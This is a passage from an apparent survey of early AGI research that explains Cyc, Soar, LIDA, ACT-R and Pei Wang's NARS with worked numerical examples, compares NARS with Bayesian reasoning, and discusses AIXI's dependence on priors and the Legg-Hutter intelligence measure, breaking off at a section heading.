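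Hanson objected that the test was unfair, because replacing every word a person hears with a random symbol would destroy that person's ability to converse too. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc's design. Hanson answered that computers already do many things that chimpanzees can't, and that nobody knew which weak abilities would lead to stronger ones.

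The renaming test proves less than Yudkowsky claimed. Logical inference depends only on the pattern of the symbols, so Cyc would draw the same conclusion about the smiling parent if every symbol were consistently renamed, though nobody could read it. The test does show that the people who typed and read the word "daughter" supplied its connection to actual daughters. Deep Blue didn't need such a connection, because the rules of chess define everything about a piece that matters to the game, but Cyc's subject was the physical and social world, which it had no way to perceive.

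Hanson also predicted that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's. This hasn't happened on any large scale. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), which proposes building a new shared resource, says that developers still write commonsense knowledge separately for each project. Cycorp's secrecy may explain some of this, although Cycorp released OpenCyc for free.

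### Soar

Unlike Cyc, which had a great deal of content and an improvised way of using it, Soar began with a carefully designed procedure and almost no content. Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. It extended the approach of Newell's General Problem Solver and added a way to learn from each search.

Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules, while a working memory describes the current situation and goal. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table, and the goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. Soar proceeds as follows:

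1. All the rules that match the situation fire together and propose actions. Any block can go on top of either of the other two, so they propose six moves.
2. Soar checks whether any rules express a preference among the moves. If none do, it can't choose, a situation that its designers call an impasse.
3. The impasse automatically opens a subgoal, to find out which move is best. Soar tries moves on an imagined copy of the situation. Putting A on B completes part of the goal, but B then can't go onto C until A comes off again. Putting B on C and then A on B completes the stack.
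4. Soar now prefers to move B onto C, which resolves the impasse. It traces which facts about the original situation led to this result and stores them as the conditions of a new rule.

The new rule is roughly that if the goal is a stack of three and all three blocks are free, Soar should first put the middle block on the bottom one. The rule isn't specific to A, B and C, so it also works with other blocks. The next time Soar faces this kind of problem, the rule fires immediately and no impasse occurs. If Soar reaches an impasse while working on a subgoal, it opens another subgoal below that one, so the same procedure handles planning at any depth.

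Soar's learning method, called chunking, mostly saves the results of reasoning that Soar could already do. It helps Soar find solutions faster but doesn't supply facts that the original rules lacked. Around 1990, researchers found that some learned rules took so long to match against working memory that they made Soar slower overall.

The best-known Soar program, TacAir-Soar, flew simulated military aircraft. In a large American exercise in 1997, it flew hundreds of missions over two days using more than 5,000 rules. People had written those rules for air combat, so the exercise showed that Soar could run a large, fast-moving task but gave little evidence of how general the architecture was.

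Laird had greater ambitions for Soar than Pennachin and Goertzel recognized. They thought it had once seemed to aim for human-level AGI but had "retreated" into testing theories about limited domains. Yet at the first AGI conference in 2008, Laird presented an expanded Soar with reinforcement learning, mental imagery, and separate memories for facts and past events. Its designers had originally tried to use only one kind of long-term memory and one way of learning, so the expansion moved Soar closer to the assembled designs.

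### LIDA

LIDA, built by Stan Franklin's group in Memphis, is based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. Baars proposed that the mind contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. In his theory, they compete for access to a shared workspace, and the winner's information becomes conscious when it reaches all the other processes.

LIDA repeats this competition several times a second. It first interprets what it senses and retrieves related memories. Small programs called attention codelets then look for particular kinds of content, such as signs of danger, and group related items into coalitions. Each coalition has an activation, a number that reflects how important its contents seem.

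Suppose a household robot has one coalition about a pot boiling over, with an activation of 0.8, another about the doorbell, at 0.6, and a third about dust on the floor, at 0.2. The pot wins, and LIDA broadcasts information about it to the whole system. LIDA then retrieves suitable actions from memory, such as turning off the stove, and a separate process picks one. Because LIDA also learns from the broadcast, it learns mainly about whatever won. On the next cycle, with the stove off, the doorbell may win. OpenCog, by comparison, divided its attention among many items at once.

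LIDA's designers had to choose and adjust the formulas for its activations, which are not probabilities or expected utilities. A badly chosen formula could make a robot answer the door when it should be attending to a pot that is boiling over.

Franklin aimed at general intelligence, and at the 2006 AGI workshop he presented LIDA as a foundation for it. His strongest practical result came from LIDA's predecessor, IDA, which he developed for the US Navy to assign sailors to new posts. IDA exchanged emails with sailors, searched databases of jobs, and balanced each sailor's wishes against the Navy's requirements. LIDA added several kinds of learning to this design, but in the 2000s much of LIDA had not been implemented.

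### ACT-R

ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon, also chooses actions with if-then rules. Its builders wanted to predict how people behave, including how long they take and what mistakes they make. Much of this depends on memory. ACT-R gives each stored fact a base-level activation, which depends on how recently and how often the system has used it:

activation = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + …)

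Each t is the time since one past use, d is the rate of decay, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the system used a fact 1 second ago and 4 seconds ago, and d is 0.5, the usual value. The more recent use contributes 1 and the earlier one contributes 1/√4, or 0.5. The sum is 1.5, so the activation is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the system doesn't use the fact for another 99 seconds, the sum falls to about 0.2 and the activation to about −1.6.

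Facts with higher activation are easier and faster to recall. In the simplest version of the model, recall time is inversely proportional to the sum of the traces, so the 99-second delay would make recall take about 7.5 times as long. Frequent use can also make up for a lack of recent use, since ten uses 100 seconds ago leave as much activation as one use 1 second ago.

This looks like a curve that psychologists fitted to experiments on forgetting, but Anderson also had a probabilistic argument for it. Around 1990 he asked what an ideal memory would do if searching took time. It should look first at the memories most likely to be useful now, and stop when the chance of finding something useful no longer justifies the effort. To do this, it needs to estimate the odds that each memory is needed, and Bayes' theorem provides a way:

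odds now = odds based on past use × effect of each current cue

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so ACT-R's full activation is the base level, which stands for the first term, plus an amount for each cue. For example, the word "bread" raises the activation of facts about butter. Multiplying the effects assumes that the cues are independent given whether the memory is needed, an assumption much like the shortcut in PLN's deduction rule.

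The decaying traces came from studying how information recurs in the environment. Anderson and Lael Schooler examined words in *New York Times* headlines, words that adults spoke to children, and the senders of Anderson's email. In all three, the odds that an item would appear again fell roughly as a power of the time since it last appeared, and rose with how often it had appeared before. Human forgetting follows a similar curve. The sum inside the logarithm therefore estimates the odds that a memory is needed. Changing the unit of time would shift every base level by the same amount, so only comparisons between memories matter. A fact with a sum of 1.5 has 15 times the estimated odds of one with a sum of 0.1.

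In the early 2000s, ACT-R also chose between competing rules by their expected gain, which is the probability of success times the value of the goal, minus the cost. If the goal is worth 20, a rule with an 80 percent chance of success and a cost of 5 has an expected gain of 11. A rule with a 60 percent chance of success and a cost of 2 has an expected gain of 10. ACT-R usually picked the first rule, but it added some random noise to reflect the inconsistency of human choices. So the architecture that stayed closest to human psychology also used Bayesian estimates and a form of expected utility, like Hutter's ideal agent.

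Anderson's group wanted a unified account of human thinking and did not present ACT-R as a plan for AGI. Researchers used it to model tasks such as mental arithmetic and driving, and in the 2000s they compared its components with brain scans. This research also produced computer tutors for algebra that follow a student's steps and estimate which skills the student has mastered. Hundreds of thousands of American students used them. Pennachin and Goertzel considered ACT-R an excellent tool for modelling how people perform fairly narrow, simple tasks, but reported that many doubted it had adequate mechanisms for large-scale creative thinking.

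## Can a reasoning system do better without probability theory?

ACT-R's builders wanted to imitate people, yet they could justify its memory formula with Bayes' theorem. Pei Wang, by contrast, thought probability theory was the wrong foundation for a generally intelligent machine. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) attaches two numbers to each belief, one for how often the evidence has supported it and one for how much evidence there is. He began designing it as a student in Beijing in the 1980s and finished his doctorate on it in 1995 at Indiana University under Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had helped translate into Chinese.

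### Too little knowledge and too little time

In *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, Wang (1995) defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. He had in mind a system with limited memory and processing power that works in real time and is open to new information. A question can arrive at any moment and may need an answer before the system has considered everything relevant. The system must also accept any input its language can express, even if the input contradicts existing beliefs or uses an unfamiliar concept. Hutter later started from the opposite assumption, that computing power is unlimited.

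The name "non-axiomatic" follows from this premise. An axiomatic system starts with a fixed set of truths, applies rules that never lead from truth to falsehood, and cannot contradict itself. In NARS, any belief that comes from experience may change, and two beliefs may conflict. In *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang used this distinction to answer the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's theorem on unprovable truths that machines cannot match human minds. He replied that the theorem applies to systems with fixed and consistent axioms, and that neither minds nor open machines work that way.

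An open system also needs a different standard of good reasoning. It cannot guarantee that its conclusions will be correct, because the future may not resemble the past. *Evidence and Uncertainty*, a set of Wang's lecture notes, therefore counts a conclusion as valid if the system's available evidence supports it.

### Two numbers for every belief

Most statements in NARS have the form "S is a kind of P", such as "crows are black things". A black crow is positive evidence for this statement, and a white crow is negative evidence. Write w⁺ for the amount of positive evidence and w for the total. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defined the two numbers as follows:

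frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

The constant k is usually 1. Suppose one coin has landed heads 8 times in 10 tosses and another 800 times in 1,000. The frequency of heads is 0.8 for both, but the confidence is 10/11 (0.909) for the first coin and 1,000/1,001 (0.999) for the second.

Confidence measures how stable the frequency is, not the probability that the belief is true. One more toss will move the first coin's frequency to either 0.73 or 0.82, while the second coin's will stay between 0.799 and 0.801. A high confidence therefore means that new evidence will change the belief very little.

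To choose between options, NARS combines the two numbers into an expectation:

expectation = confidence × (frequency − ½) + ½

With no evidence, the expectation is ½. It moves towards the frequency as evidence accumulates, reaching 0.77 for the first coin and 0.80 for the second. The value of k determines how quickly it moves. *Basic Inference*, another of Wang's lecture notes, asks how many trials a perfect record needs to beat 19 successes in 20. The answer is at least 7 when k is 1 and at least 16 when k is 10. Wang called k a "personality parameter" and thought it had no best value. The theory does not settle the choice of k, which in this respect is like a Bayesian prior.

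Evidence in NARS also includes shared properties. Suppose the system knows five properties of fish, three of which whales have, and two kinds of whale, neither of which is a fish. "Whales are fish" then has three pieces of positive evidence and four of negative evidence, for a frequency of 0.43. The probability that a whale is a fish is zero. Wang saw it as an advantage that one pair of numbers could cover randomness, vague categories and ignorance. But the frequency alone does not separate resemblance from membership, which a system needs to do if it has to bet on whether an animal is a fish.

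### Doves, swans and penguins

When NARS has two separate bodies of evidence for the same statement, its revision rule adds them together. If 9 of 10 crows were black in one set of observations and 3 of 4 in another, the revised belief rests on 12 of 14, which gives a frequency of 0.86 and a confidence of 0.93. In terms of the two original beliefs, with wᵢ = k × cᵢ / (1 − cᵢ), the rule is:

f = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

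c = (w₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + k)

The order in which the evidence arrives makes no difference. If both beliefs rest partly on the same observations, adding their evidence would count some of it twice, so NARS uses only the belief with the higher confidence.

An induction rule produces general beliefs from particular ones. If doves are birds and 90 percent of doves fly, then doves are evidence that birds fly. In an example from *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993), Wang gave the system a confidence of 0.9 in each such premise. The whole dove species then counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a piece of evidence, however many doves there are. The table shows how the belief "birds fly" changes as the system learns about three species, with k set to 1 rather than the 2 Wang used at the time.

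| Species added | Positive evidence | Total evidence | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doves, 90% of which fly | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Swans, 90% of which fly | 1.46 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Penguins, none of which fly | 1.46 | 2.43 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Observing penguins lowers the frequency of "birds fly" but raises its confidence, because contrary evidence also adds to the total evidence. In classical logic, a single penguin would refute "all birds fly".

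The system can now apply its general belief to robins, about which it knows only that they are birds. The 2001 deduction rule is:

f = f₁f₂ / (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

c = c₁c₂ × (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

"Robins are birds" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. Combining it with "birds fly" gives "robins fly" a frequency of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.64. The same steps suggest that penguins fly, but that conclusion rests partly on the penguin evidence. NARS therefore keeps the belief with a confidence of 0.9 that it received directly, which is that no penguins fly.

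Wang derived the deduction rule by first treating every number as 0 or 1 and deciding what should follow in each case. He then chose a simple formula that fitted those cases, and replaced "and" with multiplication and "or" with x + y − xy. He acknowledged that more than one formula usually fits, so his premise about scarce knowledge guided the design but did not determine its formulas. The choice of formula matters. Given that birds fly and that bats are not birds, the 2001 rule wrongly assigns high confidence to the conclusion that bats do not fly. A later version of NARS sets the frequency to f₁f₂ and the confidence to f₁f₂c₁c₂, which gives this conclusion a confidence of zero.

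### Choosing what to process next

A system with thousands of beliefs cannot try every pair of them. Wang called his solution "controlled concurrency", meaning that NARS works on many tasks at once and gives them different shares of its time. Each item in memory has a priority, and the system repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick a concept, such as "bird", at random, with a chance proportional to its priority.
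2. From the material stored under that concept, pick a task (a new belief or a question) and an existing belief in the same way.
3. Apply every inference rule that fits the pair, and store the results as new tasks.
4. Lower the priority of the items used, some faster than others. If memory is full, delete the item with the lowest priority.

Suppose a user asks whether robins fly. NARS combines the question with its belief that robins are birds and derives a new question, whether birds fly. If the question's priority is high, the system soon finds an answer and reports it. It may report a better answer later if it finds more evidence, or drop the question if other tasks displace it.

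The same question can therefore get different answers at different times. Wang concluded that NARS has an algorithm for each step but none for the problem it is solving. This is partly a matter of definition, since the computer as a whole still follows a program. In practice, nobody can state in advance how long an answer will take or how good it will be. AIXItl has both guarantees but is far too slow to use.

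### The case against a single probability

Wang first objected to Bayesian reasoning in the 1993 paper, and he returned to his objections in *The limitation of Bayesianism* (2004), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a single probability does not show how much evidence supports it, and that conditioning, the use of Bayes' theorem to take in new evidence, cannot revise the background assumptions a probability depends on.

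In the pump example, the 2 percent chance of a fault came from a record of 1,000 hours. Suppose an inspector watches for two more hours, sees a fault in one of them, and reports a rate of 50 percent. Combining the two records gives 21 faults in 1,002 hours, or 2.1 percent. But if the first estimate had come from only 50 hours, with one fault, the combined rate would be 2 in 52, or 3.8 percent. The first estimate is 2 percent in both cases, so a system that stores only that number cannot calculate the right answer.

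Wang's other objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of condition. An *explicit* condition is a statement that the system can reason about, such as "the alarm sounded". An *implicit* condition is the knowledge that a designer used to set the initial probabilities, such as the record of past faults. Wang pointed out that conditioning works only on an explicit condition that meets three requirements:

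- It must be simply true or false, whereas the designer could also use statistics and rough estimates.
- It must belong to the set of statements to which the system already assigns probabilities.
- Its probability must not be zero.

If the engineer finds out that the record of faults came from a different model of pump, the program cannot use this fact, because it has probabilities only for faults and alarms. In Wang's terms, a designer can give the system knowledge at the start that it could never learn later.

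Jeffrey's rule, a generalisation of Bayes' theorem, removes the first requirement by accepting evidence that changes a probability to some value other than 0 or 1. If A's new probability is m, the probability of any other statement x becomes:

new P(x) = P(x given A) × m + P(x given not-A) × (1 − m)

Wang objected that m completely replaces the old opinion about A. If the inspector's 50 percent is used as m, the 1,000-hour record no longer counts. A defender of the rule can answer that m should be the probability after weighing all the evidence, here 2.1 percent. That is a correct use of the rule, but it requires another method to weigh the evidence, which is the operation Wang said was missing.

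### Probabilities of probabilities

Bayesians answer the complaint about missing evidence by using the width of a probability distribution to show how much evidence a system has. For example, a system can assign a probability to every possible value of a coin's chance of heads. If all values are equally likely at first, 8 heads in 10 tosses give an average estimate of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.12. With 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the estimate is 0.80 and the standard deviation falls to 0.013.

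Peter Cheeseman, an AI researcher who defended probability in the 1980s, had made a similar suggestion. Wang objected that if a test always gives the same result, the standard deviation of the results is zero after any number of trials, although confidence should grow. This is true of the results, but the standard deviation of the distribution over the unknown bias shrinks, from 0.077 after 10 heads in 10 tosses to 0.010 after 100 heads in 100. The objection therefore fails against the stronger form of the Bayesian answer.

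Wang also objected in 2001 that a probability of a probability assumes a true value exists, when an open system cannot determine whether its observed frequencies will converge. A second level of probability also seems to require a third to express uncertainty about the second, and so on indefinitely. NARS avoids this regress because the current confidence determines how much new evidence will change it: k more pieces of evidence raise a confidence of c to 1 / (2 − c). Wang added that second-order probabilities don't allow a system to combine conflicting judgments.

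The last point does not hold for coins. The standard Bayesian method describes the unknown bias with a beta distribution, which stores a count of heads and a count of tails. Two sets of tosses are combined by adding their counts, as in NARS. When k is 1, the expectation in NARS is (heads + ½) / (tosses + 1), the same formula that each suffix tree in MC-AIXI uses to estimate the chance of the next bit. Wang noted the similarity to beta distributions. He also found that the range of frequencies possible after k more pieces of evidence is the same interval that the statistician Peter Walley had derived for betting with imprecise probabilities.

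For repeated trials of a single kind, the two approaches differ mainly in interpretation. The harder question is whether a Bayesian system can learn something its designer did not anticipate. Solomonoff induction meets two of Wang's three requirements from the start because it gives every program a prior above zero, but systems that can run in practice, such as MC-AIXI, consider far fewer hypotheses.

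Another reply is to enlarge the set of statements. *Superconditioning* (2024) represents changes of belief as ordinary conditioning in a more finely divided space of possibilities. This helps answer the charge that such changes are irrational. But a designer would have to specify the finer space before the surprising evidence arrived.

Wang made a related point in *Attempt to overcome difficulties with implicit knowledge in Bayesian updates?*, a discussion Michaud (2025) started on the mailing list of the open-source NARS project. Wang wrote that if a die turns out to have a seventh outcome, there is no easy way to adjust the old probabilities locally, so someone has to redefine them. He gave the practical example of language, where the alphabet is fixed but people keep inventing words.

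This overstates the difficulty, because a Bayesian model can reserve some probability for categories it has not yet seen, as the Church program did when it sorted days into an unspecified number of types. After seeing 99 words, for example, a model might assign a 1 percent chance to the next one being new. However, this only allows for a new word to appear. The model's existing structure must still determine how the word relates to everything else the system knows.

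### Bets and Cox's theorem

Bayesians also argue that any alternative to probability is incoherent. The Dutch book argument treats a degree of belief as the price at which an agent will buy or sell a bet. Suppose an agent assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1, losing 20 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and an agent can avoid all of them only if its prices obey the rules of probability. A second version covers changes of belief. If an agent plans to respond to evidence in any way other than conditioning, someone who knows the plan can offer it bets before and after the evidence that together guarantee a loss.

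Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, does not mention bets. It makes four main assumptions:

- A single real number can express how plausible a statement is.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
- Different ways of calculating the same plausibility must agree.

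Let F be the unknown function that combines two plausibilities into the plausibility of "A and B". With three statements, we can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. The results must agree, so F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). Under some technical conditions, the only solutions are multiplication or a rescaled version of it. The rule for "not A" then makes the plausibilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1 on a suitable scale, so the numbers behave exactly like probabilities. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who championed the theorem, concluded that probability theory is a form of logic. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, he argued that probabilities express inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to physical causes.

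Cox's theorem does not rule out NARS, because NARS uses two numbers and so rejects the first assumption. The Dutch book argument is harder to escape, because NARS reduces the two numbers to a single expectation when it acts. Wang designed the formula so that the expectations of a statement and its negation always add up to 1, which protects the system from the bets on rain but not from every Dutch book. Suppose a bag contains only red, green and blue marbles, and nobody has drawn one yet. NARS has no evidence about any colour, so each has an expectation of ½. If it bought a $1 bet on each colour at that price, it would pay $1.50 and get back $1. After 10 draws, with k at 1, the three prices would add up to about $1.05, so the guaranteed loss shrinks as evidence accumulates.

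Wang accepted that the beliefs in NARS do not form one consistent probability distribution. He based each belief on its own evidence because a system with limited resources cannot check every belief against every other. This is a reasonable defence, since practical Bayesian programs also fall short of full consistency. But scarce resources do not fully excuse the error in the marble example, which needs very little computation. A system could learn to recognise such simple cases without checking all its beliefs.

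Some Bayesians would not expect their theory to cover Wang's situation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the trouble with bayes draft* described Bayesian reasoning as how someone should reason if they were logically omniscient, meaning they already knew every logical consequence of their beliefs. On that view, the coherence arguments describe a standard, and NARS is one proposal for reasoners that cannot meet it.

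Philosophers who accept probability have also questioned conditioning. Yablo (2026) objects in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that conditioning changes the probability of the evidence but leaves all probabilities conditional on that evidence fixed. A person who learns that a statement is true may also change their mind about *what* makes it true. He proposes a more flexible rule in the style of Jeffrey's, so his objection leads to a revised probability theory and gives little support to NARS.

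### Are the two formalisms equivalent?

*PLN and NARS* (2024) compares NARS rule by rule with PLN, the probabilistic reasoning method in Novamente and OpenCog. PLN takes account of how common each category is overall. The two systems' rules give similar results when these rates are very uncertain, but when PLN assigns them high confidence, its inductive and abductive conclusions become strongly Bayesian and diverge from those of NARS.

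Abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause, can give a very different answer from Bayes' theorem. In the pump example, faults set off the alarm 90 percent of the time, and the alarm has just sounded. If NARS had seen 20 faulty hours and had a confidence of 0.9 in the alarm report, it would conclude by the 2001 abduction rule that the pump is faulty, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of about 0.44. The expectation is 0.72, whereas Bayes' theorem gives 0.27. The abduction rule ignores how rare faults are. NARS can also reach 0.27 if it has recorded that 18 of the 67 past alarms were real. The 2001 deduction rule gives that answer a confidence of 0.89, so NARS would choose it over the abductive answer. The abductive answer's low confidence is a useful warning, but a system that had to act on that answer alone would often stop a healthy pump.

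*A non-equivalence between Non-Axiomatic Logic and Probability Theory* (2025), a blog post, argues instead that probability requires mutually exclusive alternatives, such as the possible biases of a coin, whereas NARS can evaluate each belief by itself and tolerate contradictions. The post grants that both formalisms can distinguish the coin with 8 heads in 10 tosses from the one with 800 in 1,000. It also concedes that one can always describe events so that they exclude one another, and its author admits to only an intuitive grasp of Wang's wider criticism. The marbles and the pump are better evidence that the formalisms differ, because in those cases they lead to different bets.

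### What NARS programs demonstrated

Wang's thesis described a working program, NARS 3.0, and gave examples of its reasoning. *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (Version 4.1)*, a demonstration from 2000, ran in a web browser and included simple examples of deduction, induction, abduction, analogy, belief revision, reasoning about relations and concept formation. Users could also enter their own examples and inspect the system's memory.

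The demonstrations showed that one language and one set of truth values could support all these kinds of inference. Most AI programs of the time would have needed separate methods for several of them. But the examples were small, and people supplied the knowledge in the system's own formal language. The examples were too simple to show whether the priority scheme would find the right beliefs among thousands, as Wang designed NARS to do. OOPS and MC-AIXI, by contrast, had measured results on specific problems.

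Later researchers built versions of Wang's system that could act as well as answer questions. In *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, Hammer (2022) argued for agents that learn and respond in real time within strict limits on computation. He kept Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources.

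## Should engineers start from an ideal or from mechanisms that work?

Wang and Hutter began from opposite assumptions about computing power. Engineers on every AGI project also had to decide whether to approximate an ideal or to improve working mechanisms by testing them. Researchers mostly debated this in the abstract, although a test available from 2011 could in principle have compared their programs.

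### If only efficiency remains

Pennachin and Goertzel made a clear case for the ideal, even though they were building Novamente out of many parts. They considered every definition on which intelligence means maximising some quantity while interacting with a changing environment. The quantity might be reward, or the complexity of the goals that a system achieves. For any such definition, they described a simple machine with a data store, a main program that acts, and a meta-program that chooses the main program. The meta-program repeats three steps:

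1. Record the system's complete state and everything it senses in the data store.
2. Search all programs below a certain length for the one with the highest expected value, judging by the stored data.
3. Install that program as the main program.

Given enough time, this machine would meet the chosen definition about as well as any program of the permitted length could. They therefore claimed that creating AGI is mainly a matter of efficiency. They acknowledged that the result concerns machines with massive resources, which most AGI theorists considered hardly relevant to practical work. The result also assumes that an ordinary computer can carry out any process intelligence requires. Penrose rejected that assumption, but they found his case unconvincing.

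The argument helps an engineer only if the efficient solution resembles the wasteful one, as it does in chess. Practical chess programs search the same tree of moves that a perfect player would, but they skip branches that cannot affect the choice and estimate the value of positions where they have to stop.

With sorting, by contrast, the definition of a sorted list is useful for checking the answer but gives little help in finding a fast way to reach it. One way to alphabetize ten names is to try all 3,628,800 arrangements. Merge sort, which splits the list, sorts each half and merges the results, needs at most 25 comparisons. Nobody would find merge sort by trimming the exhaustive method, because it is not a smaller version of that method.

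Nobody knew whether general intelligence was more like chess or sorting. MC-AIXI is some evidence that it is like chess, because the program kept AIXI's overall structure and still worked on small problems. But Pennachin and Goertzel guessed that any AGI with limited resources would share the human mind's many specialisations. People, for example, are far quicker at seeing, talking and dealing with one another than at solving equally hard problems in the abstract. If that guess is right, a practical AGI needs a structure that AIXI lacks, because AIXI is defined with unlimited computing power.

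They also proposed a separate concept, "efficient intelligence", the ability to achieve intelligence with severely limited resources. In their example, one program scores 500 on an imaginary computer IQ test but needs 5,000 machines, while another scores 100 on a single machine. The first is more intelligent, but the second scores 1,000 times as much per machine. Wang's definition requires limited resources, so by that definition AIXI is not intelligent. Pennachin and Goertzel found this odd, since AIXI can solve any problem at least as well as a limited system can. Both definitions are defensible, but under Wang's, saying that only efficiency remains to be solved would mean that nearly the whole problem is still unsolved.

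### Heuristics as approximate inference

In blog posts of 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky defended the ideal by arguing that a heuristic works to the extent that it approximates correct inference. On this view, a rule that reliably produces true beliefs must respond to evidence roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, even if its designer doesn't know the theorem.

In the earlier pump example, the probabilistic calculation explains both why a simple rule works and when it stops working. With the same costs and alarm, the rule "stop the pump whenever the alarm sounds" leads to the same action as the full calculation if the pump is faulty in between about 6 and 513 of every 1,000 hours. But if a better pump is faulty in only 1 hour in 1,000, an alarm raises the probability of a fault to just 1.8 percent. Running the pump then costs $18 on average, while following the rule and stopping it costs $100.

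Some of the designs in this period also fit the claim. ACT-R's memory formula matches human forgetting and has a Bayesian justification. NARS estimates the next result of a coin toss with a formula that Bayesians also use. When it departs from probability theory in the marble example, it accepts bets that are certain to lose.

The claim is weaker as advice to an engineer, though, because moving one step closer to the ideal can make a system worse. Suppose the pump has a second alarm that shares the first one's sensor, so the two always sound together. A program that treats the alarms as independent applies Bayes' theorem twice and calculates an 87 percent chance of a fault. A cruder program that ignores the second alarm calculates 27 percent, which is correct. If stopping the pump cost $500, the first program would wrongly stop it, while the cruder one would rightly keep it running.

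Yudkowsky could answer that the first program was not approximating correct inference, because its model of the alarms was false. That is true, but no limited system can check every such dependence, so someone has to test which shortcuts do little harm. His argument is a good account of why heuristics succeed, but the experiments that builders of assembled systems were running were still needed.

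### When the prior is bad

Both arguments for the ideal assume that there is one correct standard to approximate. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), co-written by AIXI's inventor, casts doubt on this assumption. The prior depends on the choice of programming language. That choice makes only a limited difference to Solomonoff's predictor, but the paper proves that there is no comparable limit for AIXI.

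One of their constructions, the "dogmatic prior", can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It assigns a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy but gives no more reward once the agent disobeys. A future with no reward is worth 0 and a perfect one is worth 1. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure it is in this environment, so disobeying is worth less than 0.01 on average. AIXI then does nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than 0.01, even if another action would bring a perfect future.

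Experience cannot correct this belief, because the threatening environment looks exactly like a normal one until the agent disobeys. A predictor is safer because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. In one example, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. AIXI with the dogmatic prior follows the policy, which gets only every third bit right, so it scores worse than random guessing. If it cared only about the next reward, it would predict well, because a threat about later rewards would not affect it.

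For an agent with a finite lifetime, the "indifference prior" scrambles each action with a random bit before the environment receives it, so every action looks equally good until the agent's life ends. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds the "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter call the languages behind these priors unnatural, but they offer no definition of a natural language, and an earlier attempt to find one failed. One possible rule is to accept only languages that are easy to translate to and from a standard one, but this might not exclude the dogmatic language. With a threshold of 0.01, programs in the standard language need only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Translating in the other direction requires including the dogmatic policy, but "do nothing" takes few bits to describe. The rule also doesn't specify which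 language should be the standard.

Leike and Hutter also showed that Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies, because every policy, even doing nothing, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, they construct an environment that repeats the history up to the point where the two differ, then always rewards the policy and never rewards the rival. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of language.

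The underlying problem is that a Bayesian agent that discounts the future starts acting on its beliefs before it has explored enough. A variant called BayesExp explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible whatever the prior, a guarantee the ideal agent lacks. However, BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the guarantee by falling into a trap where even the best action earns little.

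Pennachin and Goertzel mentioned in a footnote that their meta-program needs an appropriate prior. After Leike and Hutter's result, finding one looks like a major part of the problem. An engineer who starts from the ideal has to put knowledge of the world into the prior, as Schmidhuber did when he chose and weighted OOPS's instructions by hand. Builders of assembled systems put that knowledge into their mechanisms. Starting from the ideal shows where the assumptions enter, but it does not supply good ones.

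### A score for any agent

A common test might have shown which approach was making more progress. After surveying about 70 informal definitions, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there. Success in a 3-bit environment adds at most 1/8 to the score, and success in a 10-bit environment at most 1/1,024. An agent that masters only the first therefore scores 128 times as much as one that masters only the second.

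AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, provided it uses the same programming language as the measure. This makes the measure poorly suited to settling disputes between AIXI's supporters and everyone else. Leike and Hutter showed that with a different language, AIXI can score near the bottom and an agent that does nothing can score near the top. They also pointed out that if later rewards count for little, a table listing AIXI's first few thousand actions could score nearly as well as AIXI.

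*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the weighting because the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* argues that for one choice of language, two agents can both score 0 although one in some sense strictly outperforms the other.

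### Six agents on a random tape

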